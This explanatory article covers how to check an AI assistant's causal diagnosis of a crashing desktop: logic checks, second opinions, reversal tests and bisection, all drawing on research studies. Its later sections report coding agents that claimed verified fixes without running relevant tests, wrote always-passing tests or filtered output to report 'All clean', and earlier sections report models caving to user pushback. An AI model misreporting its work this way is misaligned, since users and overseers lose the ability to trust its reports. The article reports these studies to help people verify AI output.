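Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply to these results that an explanation can't help people who have no practical way to check it. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) supports this, finding that explanations reduce misplaced trust when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that checking also has to seem worth the effort. A maze with the route drawn in is easy to check, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But with many diagnoses, a reader may need hours of testing to check a single sentence.

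Even an easy check can mislead. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites studies of people who checked their data by eye to see whether AI-written code had worked. Some studies found that this caught errors, and others that it made people overconfident in wrong results. Similarly, one evening of games without a crash can make someone too confident that a computer repair worked.

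What readers look for may also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts meant to make people think harder about an AI system's plan and the draft it wrote. People given the "Assumptions" prompt overlooked errors least often, and those given the "WhatIf" prompt did so most often. The difference was small, and the tasks involved writing rather than technical faults.

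The assistant's reply about the desktop cites no sources and doesn't contradict itself, so it has neither of the features that made participants more suspicious of wrong answers. It could take the owner weeks of gaming to find out whether the memory is unstable, but only a minute's thought about what else crashes games to judge whether the crashes "confirm" it.

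## How can a reader check the logic before running any test?

The assistant said of the desktop: "Your memory is marginally stable. Unstable memory crashes games, so the crashes confirm it. It passed the memory test because marginal memory passes short tests. Raise the voltage." A reader can find the main faults in this argument in seven steps, using only the text and what the owner already knows. The steps show whether the conclusion follows, but they can't identify what is wrong with the computer. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who follow them reach better diagnoses.

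### The seven steps

Step 1 is to split the reply into single claims. Advice usually depends on an unstated claim. "Raise the voltage", for example, makes sense only if more voltage would stop the crashes. The claims should keep the original wording where possible, because it is easy to repair a bad argument while rewriting it. A reader who changed "confirm" to "suggest" would remove a fault before noticing it.

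The second step is to mark each claim as observed, inferred or assumed, and to find the log line or measurement behind each claim marked "observed". An assumed claim is one the writer takes for granted, such as a general rule about memory.

| Claim | Status | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer crashes in games. | Observed | The owner's estimate of one session in ten |
| It passed a memory test. | Observed | The test's result screen, if the owner kept a copy |
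| Unstable memory crashes games. | Assumed | General knowledge, and true only some of the time |
| Marginal memory passes short tests. | Assumed | General knowledge, and often true |
| The memory is marginally stable. | Inferred | The crashes, plus the rule about unstable memory |
| The crashes confirm this. | Inferred | Nothing except the crashes themselves |
| More voltage would stop the crashes. | Assumed | Nothing in the reply |

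Looking for the records can raise useful questions, such as whether the owner ran the memory test before turning on the overclocking profile. If so, the clean result is almost no evidence about the memory at its current speed.

The third step is to write every conditional as "if P, then Q" and check whether the argument starts from P or Q. For example, "Unstable memory crashes games" becomes "if the memory is unstable, games crash". The assistant started from the crashes and concluded that the memory was unstable, so it used the rule backwards.

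The contrapositive is a good check on a rule. If the rule is "if the memory is unstable, games crash", its contrapositive is "if games don't crash, the memory isn't unstable". Any session without a crash would then show that the memory is stable. But unstable memory doesn't crash a game in every session, so the rule holds only some of the time.

The rule about short tests has a different problem. Sound memory passes them too, so a pass can't help identify marginal memory. The advice also relies on an unstated rule, "if the memory is marginal, more voltage will stop the crashes". It applies that rule in the right direction, from condition to result, but nobody has established that the memory is marginal.

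The fourth step is to replace each "because" with "A made B happen", then try the reverse. Suppose an assistant says that a computer passed a test because its memory is marginal. "Marginal memory made the computer pass the test" is wrong, since being marginal doesn't help memory to pass. "Passing the test made the memory marginal" is absurd. The "because" therefore introduces an excuse, rather than a cause, for a result that would otherwise count against the diagnosis.

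The reader needs to check the "so" in the reply in the same way, because it relies on the claim that unstable memory made the games crash. The crashes are very unlikely to have made the memory unstable, so the claim has cause and effect in the right order, but it is still a guess.

The fifth step is to put the events in chronological order. The reply contains no dates, so the owner has to supply them for turning on the profile, the first crash, the memory test, and any other change, such as a new graphics driver. On Windows, the built-in Reliability Monitor lists many crashes by date. The profile can't have caused a crash that happened before the owner turned it on. If the owner turned on the profile and installed a new driver on the same day, the dates can't distinguish between them as causes.

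Step 6: Name two rival causes, and work out what the owner should expect if each were true.

| | Memory unstable at the profile's speed | Graphics driver bug | Failing power supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web browsing | Rarely or never crashes | Rarely or never crashes | Rarely or never crashes |
| Short memory test | Sometimes finds errors | Finds no errors | Usually finds no errors |
| Games with the profile off | Crashes stop | Crashes continue | Crashes continue |
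| Typical crash | Varied errors | Frozen picture or driver error | Sudden restart or loss of power |

The owner already knows the results for the first two rows. The lack of crashes while browsing fits all three causes equally well, and the clean test slightly favours the two rival causes. The other rows are more useful because the expected results differ between causes, and the owner may already remember what the crashes looked like.

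The seventh step is to ask what result would show the claim to be false. No result could do that for the original reply. By contrast, the claim "The memory is unstable at the profile's speed, and the crashes will stop at the standard speed" would be false if the crashes continued at the standard speed. The memory might still be faulty in that case, because a bad module can cause errors at any speed.

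### The corrected reply

A version that survives all seven steps could run:

> Your computer crashes in about one gaming session in ten but not while browsing, and a short memory test found no errors. Memory that is unstable at the overclocking profile's speed, a graphics driver bug, or a failing power supply could each cause this, and nothing you've described clearly separates them. Did the crashes start before you turned the profile on, and was it on during the memory test? If they started afterwards, you could switch the profile off, change nothing else, and count the crashes. If they continue at about the same rate, the profile isn't the cause. About 30 sessions in a row without a crash would make it the probable cause. This is a guess so far, so I wouldn't buy memory or raise any voltage yet.

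Some readers will like the corrected reply less because it is longer and doesn't identify a cause, but it keeps the assistant's reasonable suspicion that the memory is at fault.

### Asking the assistant to reconsider

Readers can also ask an assistant to criticise its own answer. Okumura found that one sentence asking the model to reconsider its causal reasoning made most incautious answers more cautious. Okumura always sent the sentence as a follow-up in the same conversation, never with the original question in a new one, so the effect may depend partly on the model having its first answer to criticise.

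More cautious advice isn't necessarily more accurate. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tested four models on questions about medical scanners and found no reliable relationship between hedging and correctness in 5,460 free-text answers. A model can also be wrong because it is too cautious, as when GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to questions that had definite answers. Asking a model to reason carefully doesn't reliably fix its logic either. When Gu and Chen told GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step about each problem's logical structure, the share of question families it passed rose only from 60.3 to 61.7 percent.

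A blunter approach is to express doubt and see what happens. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the models had room for a full reply, they corrected 34 to 50 percent of their wrong answers, depending on the model and the questions, but abandoned 4 to 20 percent of their right ones. Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is that share, c the share of wrong answers it corrects, and k the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

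(1 − a) × c − a × k

This is positive only if a is less than c ÷ (c + k). For one model, Qwen3-4B, c was 43.2 percent and k was 13.6 percent, so challenging it helps if it is right less than about 76 percent of the time. Its accuracy started at 66 percent and rose by 5.7 points. When its replies were cut off at 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3 percent of its wrong answers and its accuracy did not improve, so challenging it doesn't help if you demand a one-word answer.

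Challenging an assistant's diagnosis probably works less well than these rates suggest. A model that gives up a wrong answer to a four-option question has only three options left, but a crash has many possible causes. If an assistant corrected just 5 percent of its wrong diagnoses and still abandoned 13.6 percent of its right ones, challenging it would help on balance only if its first diagnoses were right less than 27 percent of the time.

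A model's size also matters, at least among small models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models and found that the smallest were three to five times as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. This gap had disappeared in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

Large commercial models differ in how they respond when a user disputes their answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had models track two counters through a series of updates, then disputed their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. Under most of the polite challenges, its final answer was right 85 to 94 percent of the time when it showed new work. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in, and when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it abandoned right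 answers more often than wrong ones. In one case, it had worked through 54 rounds correctly, then said it was recalculating, showed no new work, and changed its answer to a wrong value.

A persuasive argument can also mislead a model, and an owner might supply one by pasting in a confident forum post. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option after the models had answered correctly. GPT-5.1 gave up its correct answer 23 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 97 percent of the time. The models' reasoning modes were off, which may have made them easier to sway.

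An assistant's change of mind is therefore weak evidence unless it comes with something the reader can check, such as a log entry that the first answer didn't account for. In the desktop example, "You're right, it's probably the power supply" would be no better supported than the original diagnosis.

### Asking for rivals and missing evidence

A reader can also be more specific and ask the assistant to list rival causes, the evidence for and against each, and what is still missing. *JustDiag!*, from June 2026, describes a system that does this for failures in a large data centre. The system starts with two to four possible causes and breaks each into claims that the data could support or contradict. Specialised agents look up the data and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. The system then ranks the causes but keeps the rivals, conflicts and next checks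 in its record. It can also end a case as "stalled" instead of naming a settled cause.

The test used 66 real incidents to compare the full system with a version that lacked this record-keeping. GPT-5.4 scored the final diagnoses out of 100 by comparing them with accounts from the data centre's engineers. It separately scored the records for qualities such as evidence and handling of alternatives.

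| | Without the record-keeping | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the answer | 51.0 | 57.7 |
| Score for the process | 44.0 | 50.5 |
| Cases completed | 65 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Average time | 316 seconds | 457 seconds |

Correctness makes up only 40 percent of the answer score, so the score is not a percentage of correct diagnoses. The scores also varied widely between incidents, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so luck may account for some of the gain. The higher process score is less surprising, since the system produces the kind of record that the judge rewards.

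One stalled case shows the benefit of record-keeping. A flood of connections had overwhelmed a machine and slowed its disks. The version without record-keeping named the disks as the cause and marked the case resolved. The full system ranked the flood as the more likely cause, kept the disks as an alternative, and listed one more check needed to distinguish between them.

In another case, the full system itself blamed the disks, recorded no important conflicts, and marked the case "resolved". The engineers had attributed that failure to a burst of incoming traffic. They could be wrong, but if they were right, the system named the wrong cause even though it kept a tidy record of evidence and rival explanations.

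It is also unclear which part of the method helps. In a trial on ten incidents, removing the competition between rival causes slightly raised the answer score, from 53.6 to 55.8, while removing the verdicts on individual claims lowered it to 45.9. The sample is too small to settle this, but the result fits Marozzo and Liò's finding that comparing causes without gathering new information barely improved a model's diagnoses. Owners who ask an assistant for rival causes should probably also ask what evidence would tell them apart.

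### Asking a fresh session or a second model

A model that hasn't seen the conversation might be less likely to defend the first answer. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that models reviewed their own work better in a new session. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reanalysed the data without a set of reviews of doubtful origin and found no significant difference between one review in a new session and one in the original.

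Song's main experiment used 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a new session, together found 64 of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 and missed 65. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different model, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Fewer than three in ten of GPT-5.4's complaints matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been valid. All the material was in Korean and none of it was a diagnosis, so the numbers are only a rough guide. A critic's objections still need to be checked with the same seven steps as the original reply.

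Two models may agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't confirm an explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

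Choosing a model from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges are about as correlated across companies as within one. Agreement can still be informative when models' errors are scattered, but *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out that agreement cannot reveal cases where every model gives the same wrong answer.

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the desktop's memory is unstable, and a second model identifies memory as the cause in 80 percent of cases where it is at fault. If the model also does so in 60 percent of cases where the memory is sound, because it was trained on the same online advice as the first model, its agreement raises the probability only to 31 percent. If that error rate were just 10 percent, the probability would rise to 73 percent. The owner has no way to know which error rate is closer to the model's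 actual one.

### Checking the steps formally

A formal check uses a program, rather than a second opinion, to test whether each step of an argument follows. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to translate each step into logic, and a program called a solver to test whether the step followed from the earlier steps and stated premises. When a step didn't follow, the model proposed premises that would make it follow. On three sets of questions, about logic, biomedicine and tax law, the reasoning behind only 15 to 45 percent of answers passed. Of those answers, 84 to 94 percent were right, compared with 76 to 81 percent of all answers.

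The solver checks only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If someone adds the premise "games crash only if the memory is unstable", the assistant's argument becomes valid and passes, even though the premise is false. Feng and colleagues' system lists its premises, so a reader can spot the false one. It also uses a language model to judge the premises, which helps but doesn't guarantee that they are true.

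A model can also make mistakes when it translates an argument into formal language. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes "silent correction", in which the model turns an invalid step into a true statement. The checker then accepts an argument that the writer never made. Translation can turn a valid step into a false statement, too.

### Marking the gaps

Palcuie has a simpler practice for the postmortems that Claude drafts at Anthropic. The team tells Claude to insert a "todo for a human" wherever it is uncertain, and a postmortem doesn't become official until people have resolved every one. He warns that when unchecked drafts spread through a company, people lose track of what happened, and that feeding such drafts back to a model passes on their mistakes.

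A doubt written on its own line, such as "TO CHECK: was the profile on during the memory test?", may last longer than a cautious word, and it gives the owner something to do. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that models rewriting medical text often turned phrases such as "possible pneumonia" into definite diagnoses by dropping the "possible", even though they could identify such uncertainty moderately well when asked about it. An assistant summarising a long troubleshooting conversation could drop its hedges in the same way.

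Palcuie says Claude's ability to notice its own uncertainty is imperfect and gives no figures for how often Claude marks the right passages. The marks are useful, but an unmarked passage may still be wrong. If the assistant had been confident that the crashes confirmed its diagnosis, it would have left that sentence unmarked.

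## Which tests show that a proposed cause is the real one?

Finding the desktop's real fault takes tests on the computer itself, and these differ in what they rule out.

### Reproducing the failure

Reproducing a failure means making it happen on purpose. Suppose the owner finds that one scene in one game always crashes the computer within ten minutes, even offline and with every other program closed. The crash therefore doesn't need a network connection or those other programs, and the owner can use the scene as the starting point for every later test. The fault is still unknown, because the scene uses many parts of the computer at once.

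Otero Jiménez describes a home computer that seemed to reset at random until an AI agent found that a single request to the language model was enough to trigger a reset. A computer that resets can't save its last messages, so the agent had it send its log to a second machine. The link worked in trials but carried nothing at the moment of a reset, which suggested that the hardware had cut out before the operating system could report an error.

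The reproduced failure has to match the original. A heavy stress test may crash the desktop by exposing a weakness that games never trigger, so the owner should compare the error messages and how the desktop crashed each time.

### Changing one thing at a time

A causal claim predicts what happens if one thing changes and the rest stays the same, so the most direct test is to change only that thing. If the owner switches off the memory profile and plays the same scene with the same driver in the same room, neither the driver nor the heat can explain a different crash rate. In Otero Jiménez's case, however, the graphics driver, the core of the operating system, the cables and the BIOS settings had all changed together, so the computer's earlier stability didn't single out any one of them as the cause.

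A single change often alters several things at once. Switching off a memory profile changes the memory's speed, its timings (the delays between its operations) and usually its voltage. If the crashes stop, the owner can attribute them to the profile but doesn't yet know whether the speed caused them.

Changing several things at once can show in one test that none of them is the only cause of a failure. If the computer still crashes after the owner has replaced the driver and cables and changed the memory settings, something else must be able to crash it.

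Testing takes more care when there is more than one cause. If a crash needs both a hot room and the memory profile, removing either one will stop it, but introducing only one to a working computer won't cause a crash. Removing things from the failing setup is therefore a better test than adding them to a working one. But if two separate faults can each crash the computer, removing one won't stop the crashes, and the owner may wrongly rule it out.

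### Swapping a part

The owner can replace a suspected part with a known good one, meaning one that has recently worked under a similar load. A new part doesn't qualify. If the crashes continue with a borrowed power supply, the old supply wasn't their only cause. If they stop, the old supply is a likely cause, but swapping the supplies also meant reconnecting the cables, and one of them may have been loose. Refitting the old supply would test that.

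The owner can also put the suspected part into another computer and see whether the fault occurs there. Replacing a part, however, can hide a fault elsewhere. For example, slower memory modules may stop crashes caused by a weak memory controller in the processor, and the owner would then throw away good modules.

### Off, on, off

In a reversal test, the owner removes the suspected cause, restores it, and removes it again. If the crashes stop, return, and stop again, a coincidence such as a cool week is unlikely to explain the pattern, because it would have to coincide with all three changes.

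Each stage of the test takes many runs when the fault is intermittent. Suppose the computer crashes in one session in ten and the change does nothing. There is still an almost 5 percent chance of 29 clean sessions in a row after making the change. The chance of getting those 29 clean sessions, then a crash within 29 sessions of undoing the change, then another 29 clean sessions after making it again is about 0.2 percent.

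In *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a user describes a programming tool whose AI model kept hitting its output length limit after an update. The problem disappeared when the user went back to the previous version, returned when they updated again, and disappeared when they went back once more. The model and prompts stayed the same. This is much stronger evidence that the update was the cause than a single downgrade would be, though the post doesn't say how many tasks the user tried each time. The specific change in the update that caused the problem is still unknown.

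Deliberately reproducing a failure can repeat the damage. Anthropic's account of the 44 missing tests doesn't mention anyone switching the new feature back on after Claude blamed it. Doing so would have strengthened the diagnosis but probably lost the tests a second time.

A reversal test also doesn't show whether a cause is the root cause or just a convenient place to intervene. For example, limiting a game's frame rate might reliably stop its crashes, and removing the limit might bring them back, because a lower frame rate reduces the load on a failing power supply. The high frame rate would be a cause of the crashes, but the root cause would be the power supply.

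### Searching a history by halves

Software developers usually keep a record of every change to a program, which lets them use a method called bisection to find the change that caused a failure. Suppose a program worked a year ago, fails today, and has had 1,000 changes in between. A developer tests the version after change 500. If it fails, the cause is among the first 500 changes, and if it works, the cause is among the last 500. Each test halves the number of changes that could be the cause, so ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

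*BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) states that bisection assumes that the program switched from good to bad once and stayed bad, and that the test detects the fault reliably.

An intermittent fault violates the second assumption. One crash is enough to mark a version as bad, but one clean run is only weak evidence that a version is good. If the fault appears in one run in ten, the developer needs about 29 clean runs before accepting a version as good. A search that tests five good versions and five bad ones then takes about 190 runs instead of ten.

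Even then, each bad version has almost a 5 percent chance of passing as good, so a search that tests five bad versions has about a 21 percent chance of wrongly identifying a later change as the cause. Reducing that chance to below 5 percent would take 44 clean runs for each version marked good. In its review of earlier work, *Fonte* (2022) describes a more flexible approach that treats the search as Bayesian inference, in which a clean run can lower the probability that a version is bad without ruling it out.

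The same problem affects the simpler approach of blaming the latest change when a test starts to fail. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) points out that an intermittent test can fail after an unrelated change. The paper cites a survey in which developers who often dealt with such tests were more likely to ignore real failures.

Halving the number of changes with each test is best only if every change is equally likely to have caused the bug. Gao and colleagues studied 8,172 bug reports from a compiler, an operating system and a database. On average across the three, half of the bugs came from the newest 0.69 percent of changes. For each test, they therefore divided the remaining changes into two groups that were equally likely to contain the cause, instead of two groups of equal size. This reduced the number of tests by an average of 26 percent.

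Language models can also suggest which change introduced a bug. *LLMBisect* (2025) reports that a system based on a language model identified the right change with 91 percent accuracy, compared with an average of 41.5 percent for earlier tools. A developer can check the suggestion by testing the versions just before and just after that change.

The desktop's owner could use halving to find a single faulty add-on among 16 game add-ons in four rounds, disabling eight in the first round and half of the remaining suspects in each later one. Halving would fail if the crash required two add-ons that ended up in different halves, because neither half would cause the crash on its own.

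### Why a successful fix is weak proof

Crashes can stop after a repair that didn't fix their cause, though people usually conclude that the repair fixed it. The person may have changed several things at once, or the crashes might have stopped for a while anyway. The repair may also have involved a restart, which can by itself reset a driver that is in a bad state. Changing the memory voltage in the BIOS, for example, requires a restart. Restarting without changing the voltage would test whether the restart alone stopped the crashes.

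A repair can also work by compensating for a fault somewhere else. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated organisms, each a network of 20 invented genes with one hidden fault. AI agents could raise, lower or block genes and watch the effects, then had to name the fault and propose a repair. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20, but Opus named the fault in only 11 and Sonnet in seven. All seven models in the study repaired more organisms than they diagnosed.

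*SREGym* (2026) found a similar result when it tested agents on simulated failures in cloud systems. Depending on the agent, repairs succeeded 68 to 89 percent of the time when the first diagnosis was right and 22 to 62 percent when it was wrong. A successful repair was therefore only about 1.4 to 3.1 times as likely after a right diagnosis as after a wrong one. If the first diagnosis had a 50 percent chance of being right, a successful repair would raise that chance to between 58 and 76 percent.

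The agents in SREGym sometimes succeeded by matching a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy. In other cases, they saw that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. That is good troubleshooting, so not all of their successes were lucky.

### Restoring service before finding the cause

During an outage, users need the service back more than they need an explanation. Rolling a program back to its last working version can be the right decision even before anyone knows why the rollback works. Engineers should save the logs first, because the rollback may remove the conditions they need to study.

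In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), two agents each faced a fault that called for a rollback. One rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service had recovered five minutes later. The other, Claude Code, also identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the system rejected. It then rolled the service back too late for the repair to take effect before the test ended.

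*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts. It forms and tests hypotheses, proposes a remedy, and then waits for a set time. If the alert clears, the agent stops; otherwise it investigates again. Checking the alert is a sensible way to decide whether service is back, but a cleared alert doesn't prove the diagnosis, especially if the fault comes and goes.

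The same paper reports that giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis with steps to verify it cut the time to restore service by 10 percent. Google compared incidents with and without the hypotheses, so timing alone doesn't explain the gain. However, the figure doesn't show how often the hypotheses were right.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that a rollback also removes every other change made since the old version, including security fixes. They recommend switching off only the suspect feature where possible, and doing a dry run, which predicts an action's effects without carrying it out. Otero Jiménez's computer had worked with an older graphics driver, but keeping that driver would have meant staying on an old operating system core with no further security updates.

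### Choosing the next test

A test is useful if the possible causes would lead to different results. In *EvoSCM* (2026), an agent that studies cause and effect has to choose the intervention for which its competing hypotheses' predictions differ most, and commit to those predictions before it sees the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a scoring guide for planned experiments, gives no points for prediction to a plan that doesn't state how different candidate causes would respond.

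Models have difficulty choosing tests that distinguish between possible causes. Gogleva and colleagues calculated which experiments would separate the true fault from a rival that fitted the first symptoms. The agents chose such an experiment 24.1 percent of the time, compared with 19.2 percent for random choice. Although 91 percent of sessions included at least one of these experiments, the diagnosis was right in only 30 percent of those sessions.

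Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of past experiments and two possible causes. When the records included the predicted results for each cause, the models chose correctly 88 to 100 percent of the time. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, this fell to between 51 and 74 percent. A person can help by asking the model to write down its predictions before each test, and then checking them.

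How long a test takes and whether it can be undone also matter. In the invented figures for the desktop, a driver bug was the most likely cause at 42 percent, so testing the driver would come closest to splitting the possibilities in half. But the owner can switch off the memory profile in a minute and undo the change exactly, while a new driver may introduce new bugs. Leaving the memory overclocked during the other tests also risks damaging files. These are good enough reasons to test the profile first, though starting with the driver would also be reasonable.

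### An ordered plan for the desktop

Before changing anything, the owner should back up important files, write down the crash rate and the error messages, and look for a scene that crashes more often. The table assumes one session in ten still crashes, so a clean result takes about 30 sessions without a crash. The memory test in step 4 counts as clean after several full passes without an error.

| Step | If it fails | If it stays clean |
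| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Switch the profile off, so that the memory runs at its default speed. | Something besides the profile can cause the crashes. Go to step 4. | The profile is probably involved. Go to step 2. |
| 2. Switch the profile on again. | The profile is very probably a cause, through its speed, timings or voltage. Switch it off again to check. | Luck or another change may explain step 1. |
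| 3. Keep the profile on but lower the memory speed in steps. | The step was too small, or speed isn't the problem. | The memory system is probably marginal at the profile's speed, though the modules may be sound. |
| 4. Run a long memory test at the default speed. | The memory system has a fault even at this speed. Swap modules to narrow it down. | A memory fault is less likely but still possible. |
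| 5. Install a different version of the graphics driver. | The old driver wasn't the only cause. | The old driver is probably involved. Reinstall it to check. |
| 6. Fit a known good power supply. | The old supply wasn't the only cause. | The old supply or its cables are probably at fault. Refit it to check. |
| 7. Lower the processor's speed. | A thin speed margin in the processor is less likely. | The processor may be marginal. Ask about the warranty. |
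| 8. Raise the memory voltage slightly, within the makers' limits. | The increase was too small, or voltage isn't the problem. | More voltage probably helped, but the weak part is still unknown. |

A single crash at the default speed doesn't completely rule out the profile, which may have been causing some crashes while another fault caused others. Comparing the crash rates with and without the profile would show whether it was. The order of steps 6 and 7 also matters, because slowing the processor reduces the power it draws, which could hide a weak power supply if the owner hadn't already tested the supply.

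Step 8 makes sense only if the first three steps suggest that the profile is the cause and the owner wants the higher speed. It comes late because it can damage parts and either result gives little evidence about the cause. An owner who is happy with the default speed can stop after step 1, with a working computer and a probable explanation.

### Agents that run their own tests

Coding agents can run a program, change it and run it again, so they can carry out many of these tests without a person. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* describes a 2026 system that generates several possible causes from a bug report and has a separate agent look for evidence on each.

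Current models barely need to run tests to find faults in short programs. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles. They also rewrote the programs, without changing what the programs did, to make memorised answers less useful. Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 found 96.7 to 99.9 percent of the faults in the rewritten programs just by reading the code. Instructing models to run the program and gather evidence removed 63 percent of Luna 6's remaining errors and 61 percent of Qwen 3.8's, but required processing about 15 to 27 times as much text.

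Large systems are much harder to diagnose. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs from software that runs across many machines, asking which pieces of code were responsible. GPT-6 Astra did best, finding an average of 72.6 percent of the faulty pieces, but fewer than half of the pieces it named were faulty. Its results also differed noticeably between three attempts on 14 of the bugs.

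The agents seldom recovered from a bad start. Only 26 of 124 runs ended with a diagnosis entirely outside the first two source files the agent had opened. Staying with those files is fine if they contain the bug, but in cases that Jiang and colleagues inspected, agents kept elaborating a plausible local explanation. Most of the 124 runs used older models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, so newer models may be more flexible.

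AI agents are particularly weak at reproducing faults. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents looked for bugs by using interactive software. They reached the faulty feature in 75.4 percent of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0 percent, often because they never performed the action that exposed it. They diagnosed the cause in 43.8 percent and fixed it in 41.0 percent, so once they had seen the fault, they usually diagnosed and fixed it. Jiang and colleagues observed that agents sometimes give up on testing because they try to recreate a whole incident when a smaller check would do, so a user could ask for the smallest case that still fails.

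Both raising and lowering a suspected cause may also help. The agents studied by Gogleva and colleagues named the true cause in 71 percent of sessions in which they had done both, compared with 4 percent when they had changed it in only one direction. The two-way tests may not have caused this difference, because an agent that already suspects the right gene has more reason to test it thoroughly.

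### What to ask an agent to show

A person should ask for evidence when an agent reports that it has verified a fix. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) describes agents that printed success messages without running a relevant test or wrote tests that would always pass.

The most useful evidence comes from running the same failing case before and after the change. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) took checks that had passed after GPT-5.6 Sol changed a program and reran them on the original faulty program. Of 2,548 comparable checks, 46 percent also passed on the original, so they couldn't have detected the bug. In one of their illustrations, a program formats dates wrongly for some countries, and the agent checks only that the output is text.

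Without any prompting about its evidence, the agent finished 23.8 percent of runs with no better support than such checks. That share fell to 21.4 percent with a general reminder, and to 13.6 percent when Xu and Wu automatically reran each passing check on the faulty program and told the agent the result. The better evidence made the agent's claims easier to trust, but the share of successful repairs hardly changed.

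A person should also ask for the exact command and its complete output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with records of the agents' work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 percent). One agent reported "All clean" after filtering a checking tool's output down to a line showing that the tool had run. The filtering could have hidden errors. Another agent reported that a new version was healthy, but the health check had examined the old one, so the output should also show which version the agent tested.

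Some of the reports Yang and colleagues examined stated untested causes as facts. An agent blamed one component for an audio player's silence, although its observations didn't show whether that component or another was responsible. The way to test that explanation is to ask what result would have been different if another component were at fault.

The 37 percent covers every kind of false or unsupported claim in a report. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted only runs that ended with the agent saying it had verified its work when no relevant check after its last change supported that. It found 22 such runs out of 510 in one group and 32 out of 510 in the other, or about 4 and 6 percent. An AI assistant reviewed these records, and people didn't check them independently.

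*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that something other than the model that proposed a change should confirm that the program went from failing to working. For the desktop, the owner can do this by playing the same scene with the profile on and then off, and counting the failures each time.

### When no test is possible

Sometimes nobody can run the test that would show whether a proposed cause is the real one. The failure may have happened once and left no logs, reproducing it may be too dangerous, or the owner may need the computer tonight. It is then sensible to take the most promising reversible step and record the cause as unconfirmed. For the desktop, that step is switching off the memory profile.

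The record matters because people easily forget that a workaround was never a diagnosis. An earlier power supply in Otero Jiménez's computer really had been at fault, and replacing it had cured an earlier problem. This made the power supply an obvious suspect when the computer began to reset again, although the evidence pointed elsewhere. A useful record for the desktop would keep the observations apart from the guess and name the next test:

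> The computer crashed in about one gaming session in ten with the memory profile on. The profile was switched off on 3 May, and nothing else was changed. The computer has not crashed in the 12 sessions since, but that would happen about 28 percent of the time even if the change did nothing. Unstable memory is suspected but unconfirmed. The next test is to continue to 30 sessions with the profile off, then switch it on again. If the computer crashes with the profile off, the graphics driver and power supply should be tested.
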